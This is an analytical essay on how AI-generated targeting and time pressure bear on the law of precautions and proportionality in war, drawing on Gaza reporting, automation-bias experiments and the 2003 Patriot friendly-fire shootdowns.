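*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, warns that AI can generate targets faster than people can validate them. If a force then skips a check because it has run out of time, can it say that the check was not feasible?

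In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch accepts that the feasibility of precautions depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints. But it argues that a party that shortens the time for verification by choosing to use AI cannot plead that "self-imposed compression" as its reason for skipping precautions. For this argument it cites a law journal article, Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), but no judgment. No court appears to have decided the question.

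The attacker can draw several replies from existing law. The usual definition of "feasible" covers all the circumstances at the time, including military ones, and makes no exception for those the attacker created. Under Britain's military manual, commanders are to consider the urgency of the situation. The British military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers added the staff and time available for the decision. Wolf also counts delay as a military disadvantage to weigh against the civilian lives a precaution would save.

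Lawyers also judge commanders on what they knew when they decided. US forces must assess the information available to them in good faith, according to the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, and a commander who does so can make an honest mistake without breaking the law.

Speed and surprise are lawful aims in war. Under the rule on warnings, an attacker may stay silent if a warning would seriously endanger the operation. This exception would be nearly useless if circumstances the attacker chose, such as surprise, could never count. Human Rights Watch's position is therefore too broad if it means that an attacker's own timetable can never affect which precautions are feasible.

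But the exception for surprise applies only when an attacker needs surprise, and a similar limit should apply to haste. In 1999 NATO controlled the air over Yugoslavia so completely that it could hardly claim to need surprise, and it did issue warnings. An attacker who relies on speed should likewise be able to explain what it would lose by waiting. Pointing to a timetable is not enough, because a force could then make any precaution unfeasible by planning to act quickly.

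It also matters whose decision a lawyer examines. A speaker at a round table of the IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, said that the duty to take precautions rests on people with the authority and practical ability to take them. A reviewer with 40 files and one shift may have done everything possible with each file, but usually cannot shorten the list. The commander who set the number of files can shorten it, and probably had more time to think about that decision.

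The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. Doubling the number of targets without adding reviewers weakens such a system. The commanders' duty is a better legal basis for Human Rights Watch's conclusion than a rule that no one may use haste as an excuse. Reviewers could still cite the shortage of time, but the people who planned the campaign would have to justify that shortage.

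The most difficult objection is that trained reviewers are scarce. Sassòli and Quintin accept that a force with few precision weapons may save them for targets that are important or near many civilians, and that it has no duty to buy more. A government could say the same about reviewers. The comparison works for deciding how to assign them, and it makes sense to give the riskiest files the most attention.

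A shortage of reviewers does not by itself permit a force to strike unchecked targets. Rogers considered pilots who could verify a target only by flying dangerously low. He concluded that they should not attack if the lack of verification put civilians in real danger and no friendly forces were in immediate danger. The case against striking an unchecked AI-generated target is stronger in one respect, because the attacker can end the shortage of reviewers by taking targets off the list.

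An attacker might also point to its overall record. The 1999 committee wrote that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if the precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. That is reasonable for a small campaign, but if precautions had worked for 99 percent of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days in Iran, they would still have failed for about 130.

A staff that learns that hurried checks miss civilians also has less excuse for continuing to work at the same pace, even if the attacker set it. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission faulted Eritrea for not acting to prevent a recurrence after one of its attacks missed its targets.

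### A gun and a building

Suppose an enemy gun is shelling a company of soldiers from an orchard, and its crew will probably drive it away within ten minutes. Radar has traced the shells back to the gun. Enemy artillery is always a military objective, but as the Lieber Institute notes, it moves so easily that its last known position may no longer be a valid target by the time return fire lands. Delaying the return fire can therefore make it less accurate.

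A drone can reach the orchard in three minutes and show whether the gun is still there and whether anyone is in the farmhouse beside it. That check is feasible, but watching the farmhouse overnight is not. If no drone is free, the commander may have to rely on the radar and what the staff already know about the farmhouse. The expected harm must still not be excessive, but the soldiers are under fire and the enemy has largely set the deadline.

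The attacker's own haste could still count against it. Suppose headquarters had dropped the drone check from its procedure to cut the average response from six minutes to three. If the gun stays in place for ten minutes, the force gains little by responding three minutes sooner and would struggle to show that the check was impracticable.

Suppose an office building appears on a list of 400 targets for the day. The file describes it as an army headquarters, but the latest evidence is two years old. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts can spend an average of 36 minutes on each target. A proper check of the building would take two hours of work and a day of watching who goes in and out.

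The building will still be there tomorrow. If it does contain a headquarters, waiting gives that headquarters another day to work, which is a real military disadvantage. But suppose that two in every 100 such files are wrong, and that a strike on the wrong building would kill 50 civilians. Checking 100 buildings would then prevent two mistaken strikes and 100 deaths, an average of one death per building checked, assuming the checks catch every error. These figures are invented, but a staff that has measured its errors could use real ones.

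Haste is a weaker excuse here because the 36 minutes result from the length of the list and the number of reviewers, both of which the attacker controls, and not from anything about the building. A commander who cannot check all 400 buildings today can strike those that staff have checked and leave the rest until tomorrow.

A building can also be an urgent target, for example when the staff inside may be about to order an attack or an enemy general is visiting for an hour. In those cases the attacker can identify what it would lose by waiting. It may also want to hit many headquarters at once, before any of them can react. That is a legitimate military reason for a fast opening day, but an attacker who plans such a strike usually also chooses the date, and can finish checking the buildings before then.

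### Whether the law can require AI

If software can verify targets better than people can, the duty to do everything feasible to verify them may sometimes require a force to use that software. The closest precedent is the long debate over whether forces must use precision-guided weapons.

Some lawyers and military manuals hold that attackers may choose any lawful weapon as long as civilian harm is not excessive. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons but must use those they own where practically possible. Sassòli and Quintin are more cautious about a general duty, though they agree that better equipment raises the standard. They apply the same reasoning to surveillance and expect a force with drones to know more about its targets than a force without them.

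The reasoning about drones extends easily to software such as the tool Shanahan would like, which would flag a target when another source contradicts the file. If a force had such a tool, had shown that it caught errors and could run it in seconds, it would be hard to argue that the force did everything feasible if it left the tool off. Wolf sees no inherent reason why AI must wrongly mark more civilians as targets than people do.

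The force would need evidence that the tool works where the force intends to use it. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) describes how software that looks for threatening movement could mistake a disabled civilian for a threat because the person walks differently or uses equipment missing from the training data. Such a tool might reduce total errors while increasing the danger to disabled people. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) also warns that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

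Even if a force had a duty to check targets with AI, it would not have a duty to use AI to find them. Nor would the duty justify removing a human reviewer who still catches errors that the software misses. Suppose the software cuts the time needed to check a list of targets from two hours to one. The force can finish an hour earlier, or use that hour to look for problems that the software cannot detect. If it doubles the length of the list instead, checking the extra targets will take up the hour saved.

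## Proportionality when harm and advantage are weighed quickly

A strike may endanger civilians even after a staff has verified the target and taken every feasible precaution. The commander must then decide whether the expected harm is too great for what the attack would achieve. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that the rule is customary law in both wars between states and internal conflicts. It therefore binds the United States and Israel, although neither has joined the treaty.

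The proportionality rule does not contain the word "feasible". Lack of time can excuse a commander for skipping an impracticable check, but not for launching an attack he or she expects to do excessive harm. The danger is that a hurried commander will expect less harm than a slower assessment would have revealed.

### The reasonable commander

The usual test comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted a Bosnian Serb general over the shelling and sniping of civilians in besieged Sarajevo. An attack is disproportionate if a sensible, well-informed person in the attacker's position, who made "reasonable use" of the information at hand, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers generally call this the "reasonable military commander" standard, after the one proposed earlier by the committee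 that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the ICTY prosecutor.

According to the ICTY's summary of the case, the judges found one shelling disproportionate even though half its victims were soldiers, because excessive harm to civilians was clearly foreseeable when the attackers planned it.

The hardest part of the test for a hurried staff is making "reasonable use" of information. If yesterday's imagery shows families moving into a building and the commander reads only a one-line summary, the commander can truthfully say that nobody mentioned the families. A court could reply that a reasonable commander would have looked at the image. The defence would answer that the test puts the reasonable person in the commander's own circumstances, including the shortage of time. This again raises the dispute about self-imposed haste, which no court appears to have settled in this context either.

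A hasty misjudgement can break the proportionality rule without being a crime. To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, prosecutors must prove that the person attacked wilfully and knew of the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely.

### What software can estimate and what it can't

The 1999 committee thought the rule was easy to state but hard to apply, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values". It gave two easy cases, though most real cases lie between them. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people in it knit socks for soldiers, but may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby.

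For a strike on a fuel depot at the edge of a town, software can estimate how far the blast will reach and which walls will fall. With data on who lives nearby, it can also estimate deaths. It multiplies the number of people in each building by their chance of being killed, then adds up the results. If one house holds six people, each with a 50 percent chance of dying, and another holds ten people, each with a 10 percent chance, the estimate is four deaths.

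The same average of four deaths would result from a 10 percent chance that 40 people are sheltering in the depot's offices, where all of them would die. Many commanders would treat the two situations differently, but the rule includes no instructions for doing so.

The advantage is harder to estimate. Analysts can work out that losing the depot would delay the brigade by two days, but how much that delay matters depends on the rest of the campaign. It may matter a great deal if friendly troops need the time to cross a river, and hardly at all if the brigade has no orders to move. A change in the commander's plan can therefore change the advantage of destroying the depot, even if the depot itself stays the same.

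Even with perfect figures for harm and advantage, someone has to decide whether four deaths are excessive for a two-day delay. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same answer, or that commanders from different armies always would. It also left open how much risk attackers must accept for their own forces to spare civilians. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, reports that experts whom the ICRC convened in 2016 to clarify the word "excessive" made little progress. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty had suggested that very extensive civilian losses are always excessive, but other lawyers heavily criticised this as a misreading of the text.

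The committee did expect reasonable commanders to agree in many cases, and little is lost by deciding those quickly. Attacking a lone tank in a desert, for example, needs hardly any weighing. Time matters most in disputed cases, where a commander might want to ask what the two days are for, or whether another target would do.

### Casualty estimates and thresholds

The standard US method for estimating civilian harm has five levels of analysis and combines observed data with probability models. Vestner describes one program that estimates how many non-combatants are in an area and uses the vehicles there to infer what sort of people they are. The output is a number, which the commander must still judge.

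A force can also set in advance the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs more senior approval. The US military called this number the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" and sometimes set it at zero. The Pentagon had dropped the term from its doctrine by 2018 but kept thresholds for referring strikes to a higher level.

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is the most detailed public account of such limits in a recent war. It draws on New York Times reporters' interviews with more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials, and describes four levels of risk in Israeli procedure, which allow for no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten and up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely rose to ten or above. At 1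 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, military leaders made the highest level the standard. Mid-ranking officers could then risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. Senior commanders also approved a small number of attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew would each put more than 100 civilians at risk.

Israel's military acknowledges that it changed its rules of engagement after 7 October but says its forces have consistently used lawful means and methods. It argues that the scale of the Hamas attack, fighters hiding among civilians and an extensive tunnel network affect which precautions are feasible. From November 2023 it tightened some of the rules and halved the limit on civilian harm in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat.

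A limit of 20 does not by itself prove that any strike was unlawful. Twenty deaths might be proportionate if the target had exceptional value, though even one might be excessive if the target was trivial. A lawyer judging a strike would need to know what advantage the officer expected from it. The reporting shows that the limits changed what officers could approve on their own, and the pattern of deaths is consistent with that. Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people.

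### How a threshold becomes a rule

A numerical limit on civilian harm leaves out military advantage, which is half of the legal test. For example, two strikes might each endanger 15 civilians, but one would kill a commander who is about to launch an attack and the other a lookout. An officer who weighs each case might approve the first and reject the second. Under a limit of 20 civilians, the officer has the authority to approve both without referring either to anyone more senior.

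Even when the expected harm is below the limit, the law requires the officer to weigh it against the advantage. A busy officer may instead approve any strike that falls below the limit. Israel's leaders would then have made the judgement for thousands of strikes on the afternoon of 7 October, before anyone had proposed most of the targets.

Deciding in advance can also protect civilians. A limit of zero or five civilians at risk, set in peacetime by people with time to think, could be much stricter than the law requires, and would stop an angry or frightened officer from approving a strike that endangers 15. How much it protects civilians depends on where the limit is set and on whether officers still weigh harm against advantage for strikes that fall below it.

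A threshold also makes the decision depend heavily on the estimate of how many people are present, and in Gaza that estimate was often crude. The military divided the territory into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If phone use had fallen to a quarter, they counted a building with 40 pre-war residents as holding ten people, well under the limit. But if a power cut had disconnected half of the phones still in the area, the correct estimate was 20. If relatives from elsewhere had moved in, there might have been 60 people inside, and the officer's estimate would still have been ten.

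Officers had better methods, such as tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, but this sometimes took more than an hour. Kingsley reports that officers often lacked the time for such checks on low-ranking targets, and that hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In November 2023, a strike carried out seven hours after the last check killed two women, but the intended target, a money changer, had already left.

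When the military reviewed its strikes, it rarely counted the civilians killed, so officers had almost no way to find out how wrong the model was. Senior US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model's accuracy.

### Dorsey's case against quantification

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, has made the most developed criticism of this way of working. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) and related work, she argues that armed forces have spent decades turning legal judgements into numbers, and that AI will speed this up. She traces the habit to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and mistook the scores for progress.

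Her argument is partly psychological and partly legal. The psychological part is mostly about anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it. A commander who sees an estimate of eight deaths and a limit of 20 starts out thinking the strike is well within bounds, and new information may then change that view less than it should. Software strengthens the effect because it produces a precise-looking figure for every target, even when the data are poor. The models it uses often omit secondary explosions, which at a fuel depot could do more damage than the bomb.

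This is plausible, but Dorsey supports it with general research on judgement and reports from recent wars, not experiments on commanders. Nobody has published a comparison of commanders who weighed the same strikes with and without a numerical estimate. Some commanders who get no estimate may also imagine no civilians at all.

The legal argument is stronger. Dorsey treats proportionality as a final safeguard that applies once the attacker has taken all feasible precautions and still expects to harm civilians. The attacker must also keep looking for further precautions while weighing the harm. In a report on an expert meeting, the ICRC similarly says that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

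When a strike falls below a threshold, it matters whether staff consider precautions before checking the number. Suppose a strike on an office would kill an estimated 12 people at noon but two at midnight, and the force would lose nothing by waiting. The noon strike would be unlawful because waiting would be a feasible precaution, even though 12 is below the threshold of 20 and might be proportionate to the target's value. An officer who goes straight to the threshold would not consider waiting, and so could skip a legal duty while staying within the limit.

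Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible.

### The case for numbers

Vestner, who directs research at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects the opposite effect on the law. He argues that programmers can't code a word like "excessive", so a state that wants AI to help with proportionality must specify what the word means. He thinks this will make the law more objective, and also more determinate if allies share their specifications and agree on values. Much of his paper is a prediction about what states will do, but it points to a weakness in the present system, which is that nobody can easily tell whether two commanders apply the same standard when each weighs lives privately.

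He cites a computational model of proportionality built by other researchers. It divides harm into civilian deaths, injuries and damage, and advantage into items such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy. The model gives each item a weight and a probability, then compares harm with advantage.

The arithmetic is simple once someone has chosen the weights. If a strike is expected to cause four deaths and delay the brigade by two days, weights of 10 per death and 25 per day give a harm of 40 and an advantage of 50, so the strike passes. If the weight of a death is 15 instead, the harm is 60 and the strike fails. The only change is in one person's opinion of what a life is worth against a day's delay, which is still a judgement when a model records it as a number.

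Recording it is still useful because a reviewer could discover that a staff had accepted 15 expected deaths for a lookout and refused five for a general, and could ask why. But consistent decisions can still be unlawful, since officers could all apply the same bad limit. Vestner also acknowledges that states may prefer to keep the law vague because this gives them room to act. A government that wrote down how much weight it gives a civilian life would give its critics evidence to use against it.

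Numbers seem most useful for the inputs to a proportionality decision and for checking the results afterwards. They are least reliable as a substitute for the decision, and commanders are most tempted to use them that way when they have only a few minutes.

### A simulated assessment

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) tries to model the weighing over time. It simulates a human planner and an AI system jointly assessing a hypothetical operation, and does not test real decisions. The pair have an hour to assess a cyberattack that would disable a coastal city's air defences for 60 minutes so that aircraft could enter, but might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

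The simulation consists of equations. The researchers assigned starting values to the human's expertise (0.50), the AI's competence (0.40), the human's trust in the AI (0.40), their shared awareness of the situation (0.25), the AI's authority (0.20), the human's mental workload (0.30) and uncertainty about the environment (0.35). The AI's authority changes at a rate of 0.45 times trust, plus 0.35 times shared awareness, minus 0.25 times uncertainty. At the start this rate is 0.18, so the AI gains authority.

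The proportionality score stayed slightly above zero for roughly the first half-hour, then fell after trust collapsed and the AI lost its authority. It was positive for 44 percent of the window, or about 26 minutes if the window is the full hour. Maathuis and Cools treated this as a failure to meet the legal standard, which meant the team should delay, replan or abandon the attack.

No commander or AI system took part in the study. The starting values describe an imagined team, and the researchers did not fit the equations to records of real decisions. They also made military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so the advantage fell when the human stopped trusting the software, and this choice largely determines the result. In reality, disabling an air defence network is worth the same to the pilots whether or not a planner trusts the software. The law also has no score that must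 stay above zero for some share of an hour. The 44 percent figure comes from the equations and does not measure how often real teams judge correctly.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful already implies that an assessment can change while planning continues, so an approval from minute 10 may no longer hold at minute 50. The exercise illustrates this, but no simulation is needed to establish it.

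### When many small attacks add up

Article 51(5)(b) applies to "an attack", and staffs usually assess strikes one at a time. If a force makes 400 strikes a day and expects each to kill two civilians, it expects 800 civilian deaths a day, even though each strike may look acceptable in its own file.

A large total doesn't prove that any single judgement was wrong. If harm and advantage both simply added up, 400 proportionate strikes would make a proportionate day. There are at least three reasons why they may not add up:

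- **Overlapping advantage.** Ten files may each claim that destroying a depot will delay the brigade by two days. If the brigade is already stuck after the fourth strike, the other six achieve little, but the civilians near those depots die all the same.
- **Compounding harm.** A town can lose one pumping station and still have water. The loss of the fifth may leave it with none.
- **Shared errors.** Random mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of strikes. If a model counts only half of the people present, it does so in every file, and an expected 800 deaths become 1,600.

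In the Kupreškić case in January 2000, ICTY judges suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together breach international law, even if none clearly did so alone. The committee on the NATO bombing called this progressive but ambiguous. In its view, lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. It read the judges as calling for an overall comparison of civilian victims with the campaign's goals.

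The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court also extends the assessment beyond the single strike, but only for military advantage. Dahl (2017), a former judge advocate general of Norway, explains in *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)* that the crime requires harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. An attacker who relies on the advantage of a whole operation should, in fairness, also have to count the civilians harmed by the whole operation. Otherwise the attacker weighs the whole operation's advantage against the harm from one strike. Lawyers have not settled whether the law should be read this way.

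The committee did consider the total toll of NATO's campaign, which it estimated at about 500 civilians killed in 10,484 strike sorties, or roughly one for every 21. It saw no sign in these figures of a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. An Israeli order of 8 October 2023 set a cumulative limit, allowing strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The order thus allowed strikes to endanger as many civilians in one day as NATO's whole campaign was estimated to have killed, though not everyone endangered would necessarily die. Officials described the order as a precaution to cap the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that officers might read it as a quota to fill. The military removed the limit two days later and did not set another daily total, so officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were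 lawful.

Even lawyers who assess each attack separately must take account of the circumstances at the time, including what earlier strikes have destroyed. A commander considering a strike on the last of a town's five pumping stations has to know whether the other four have been destroyed. If several teams approve strikes on all five in the same hour, using the same morning's data, each team will assess its own strike as though the other four stations were still supplying water.

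## What people do with machine advice when time is short

Someone on one of those teams could still realise that the five strikes together would cut off the town's water, but only by looking beyond the file on the screen. Psychologists have studied for decades when people look further and when they accept a machine's answer. Some newer experiments also vary how long people have to decide. Their participants were mostly students, doctors or paid online volunteers, so some of the evidence about war has to come from accidents.

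### Wrong advice, good advice and missing options

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. An officer shows this bias by approving a strike on a school bus because software labeled it a troop carrier, even though the picture plainly shows a bus. The term also covers overlooking a threat because the software raised no alarm.

People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A safeguard that only makes people more suspicious of software could therefore lead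 to civilian deaths.

In both cases the person has at least seen the advice. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, worries more about options that never reach the screen. Software might search hundreds of buildings and show a commander the single "best" target, after filtering out the other candidates and any competing explanation of what the building is. The commander can then only approve or refuse. Even someone with no automation bias could still choose badly, because the screen shows nothing to weigh against the recommendation.

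Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, illustrates the problem with a training exercise. Software monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with his head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The software moved the camera covering that exit down its list and ranked cameras with higher-confidence matches above it. An analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage by hand, after data from another sensor suggested he had left.

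This is one anecdote, and nobody has measured how often the triage trap occurs. Human staffs also filter targets before a commander sees them, but the commander can ask an analyst what else was on the shortlist. With software, that is possible only if the designers kept a record of the rejected candidates. Without that record, giving the commander another hour to study a single target will not reveal the alternatives.

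### The West Point experiment

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Their results, published in 2024, suggested that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and that people who knew more were less prone to this. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point volunteered for the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

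Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some of the features hidden. They gave a first answer, then usually received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers labelled the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

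In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of cases (20 of 516), and the civilians in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

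Kahn and colleagues report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks shaky because they counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it. They say they limited the analysis to cases where the AI contradicted the first answer, but their count of 516 cases is close to the total of about 524 easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce for 236 cadets. The 44 percent therefore probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

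The finding on automation bias is more robust, but it doesn't establish that training made the difference. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians, and they did the task three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. They also got 77 percent correct in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The gap in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they can't prove it. There is some reason to doubt that exposure to AI helped, because a person's background in AI had no detectable effect in their model once it separated cadets from civilians.

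The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was labeled as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting tested systems more would be sensible with real equipment, but in the experiment the advice was just as likely to be wrong under either label. Officers who learn this habit rely on the testers to have done their job well.

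All the participants had a time limit, but the main results do not separate the seven-second rounds from the ten-second ones. The experiment is good evidence that future officers can resist bad advice within seconds, but it does not show whether more time would have helped them.

### Experiments that vary the time

None of the experiments that compared shorter and longer times reports using military decision-makers. In the most direct one, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 American volunteers judged whether each of 78 pairs of face photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. The volunteers answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that they knew to be 92.3 percent accurate, and answered again.

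After receiving the machine's advice, people changed their answer in 17.7 percent of cases when they had two seconds to view the material and 14.8 percent when they had ten. Hurried people made more mistakes at first, so the mostly accurate advice differed from their answers more often. This may explain the gap even if haste didn't make them more trusting. The advice raised their accuracy from 65 to 79 percent overall, and helped most when time was shortest.

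When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by about 31 percent of its starting level with ten seconds of viewing time and 44 percent with two. That difference could easily be due to chance, but each block contained only two such mistakes, so the experiment could also have missed a real effect of viewing time. In every condition, participants did worse with the system's help than the system would have done alone, because they overruled some of its correct verdicts and followed some of its wrong ones.

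In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested professionals on familiar work. Twenty-eight pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with AI predictions. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if a pathologist started on the correct side of a clinical threshold and crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 percent each. But the mistakes made with the countdown were larger, off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. Pathologists also relied on the AI more with the countdown, scoring 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it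 completely. If a pathologist's own estimate was 20 percent and the AI's was 40, the final estimate would be 30.8 percent instead of 29.6.

Nineteen cases are too few to be confident about the size of the mistakes. No group repeated the task without AI either, so some of the reversals may be people who simply gave a different answer two weeks later. The averages for all the images, in percentage points of error, show why hospitals might want the software anyway:

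| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Hurried pathologists with AI were slightly more accurate than unhurried ones without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test that difference, but it cautions against treating all reliance on software as a failure.

The experiment that most resembles military work had the weakest design. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, put 17 people with an average age of 24 in a virtual-reality drone over a dark landscape. Participants had 2.5 seconds to decide whether an object was a target, while a marker turned red or blue to show the AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong and its assessment appeared immediately, participants were right 50.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. When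 the wrong assessment appeared about a second later, they were right 61.1 percent of the time.

The one-second delay may not explain the whole 11-point difference in accuracy, because the slow AI was more reliable than the fast one (90 percent versus 78 percent). The paper is also inconsistent about whether its blocks of trials varied the AI's speed or the participants' workload. The result fits the idea that the order of information matters, since the delay let people form their own impression before the AI's colour appeared, but that idea needs a cleaner test.

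*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making (2024)* also reports that time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and led people to follow more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice.

Together, these experiments suggest that haste tends to make people rely more on the machine's advice, which helps when the advice is right. It is still uncertain whether hurried people also accept more of the machine's errors.

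### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the criteria for that classification were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

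Two other sources of information failed. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's electronic challenge and identified the aircraft as friendly. FlightGlobal reported that the transponder had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. Parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working without its normal links to headquarters. The soldiers launched the missile themselves, but they had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

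The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is an unusually clear case where waiting would have saved lives. But the soldiers believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. Even a crew that was not under threat would have had little time. A student presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allows 10 to 60 seconds to identify a target and 20 more to prepare a missile.

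In April another Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar.

US Central Command's investigation of the Tornado's loss found no negligence. It concluded that the crew that shot the jet down had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry named the misidentification as the immediate cause, but also criticised the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

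The two findings are compatible. If a crew trusts the software because the Army taught it to, the people who wrote the procedure are largely responsible for the mistake. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an operator's bias from an organisation's instruction to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The Patriot cases therefore limit how much reassurance we can take from the West Point result, since military training can also teach people to defer to machines.

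A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), reached a similar view of all three incidents. In passages quoted by MIT Technology Review, it described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. The 40 American batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft, and the electronic identification system "performed very poorly". According to SpaceNews, the panel thought the Patriots had too much autonomy and their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The panel still called the system a substantial success because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

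The Army had known about the identification problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on a July 2003 briefing, which said that the system had positively identified too few aircraft in past exercises and tests in the region. The briefing recommended running Patriots manually and making every effort to avoid batteries working alone. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board, which wrote that it "remains puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

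Talbert sees the Patriot cases as misplaced trust rather than a triage trap, because the crews could see the contrary evidence. This seems only partly right for the Tornado case, because much of the information that would have settled the matter was on screens elsewhere.

### When more time helps

If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had just kept watching for a few more seconds, the plane's changing flight path would probably have corrected the system's mistake. An analyst can also gain new evidence just by waiting for another image of a building or watching overnight to see whether families return. Time also helps when the evidence is already available but nobody has had a chance to read it.

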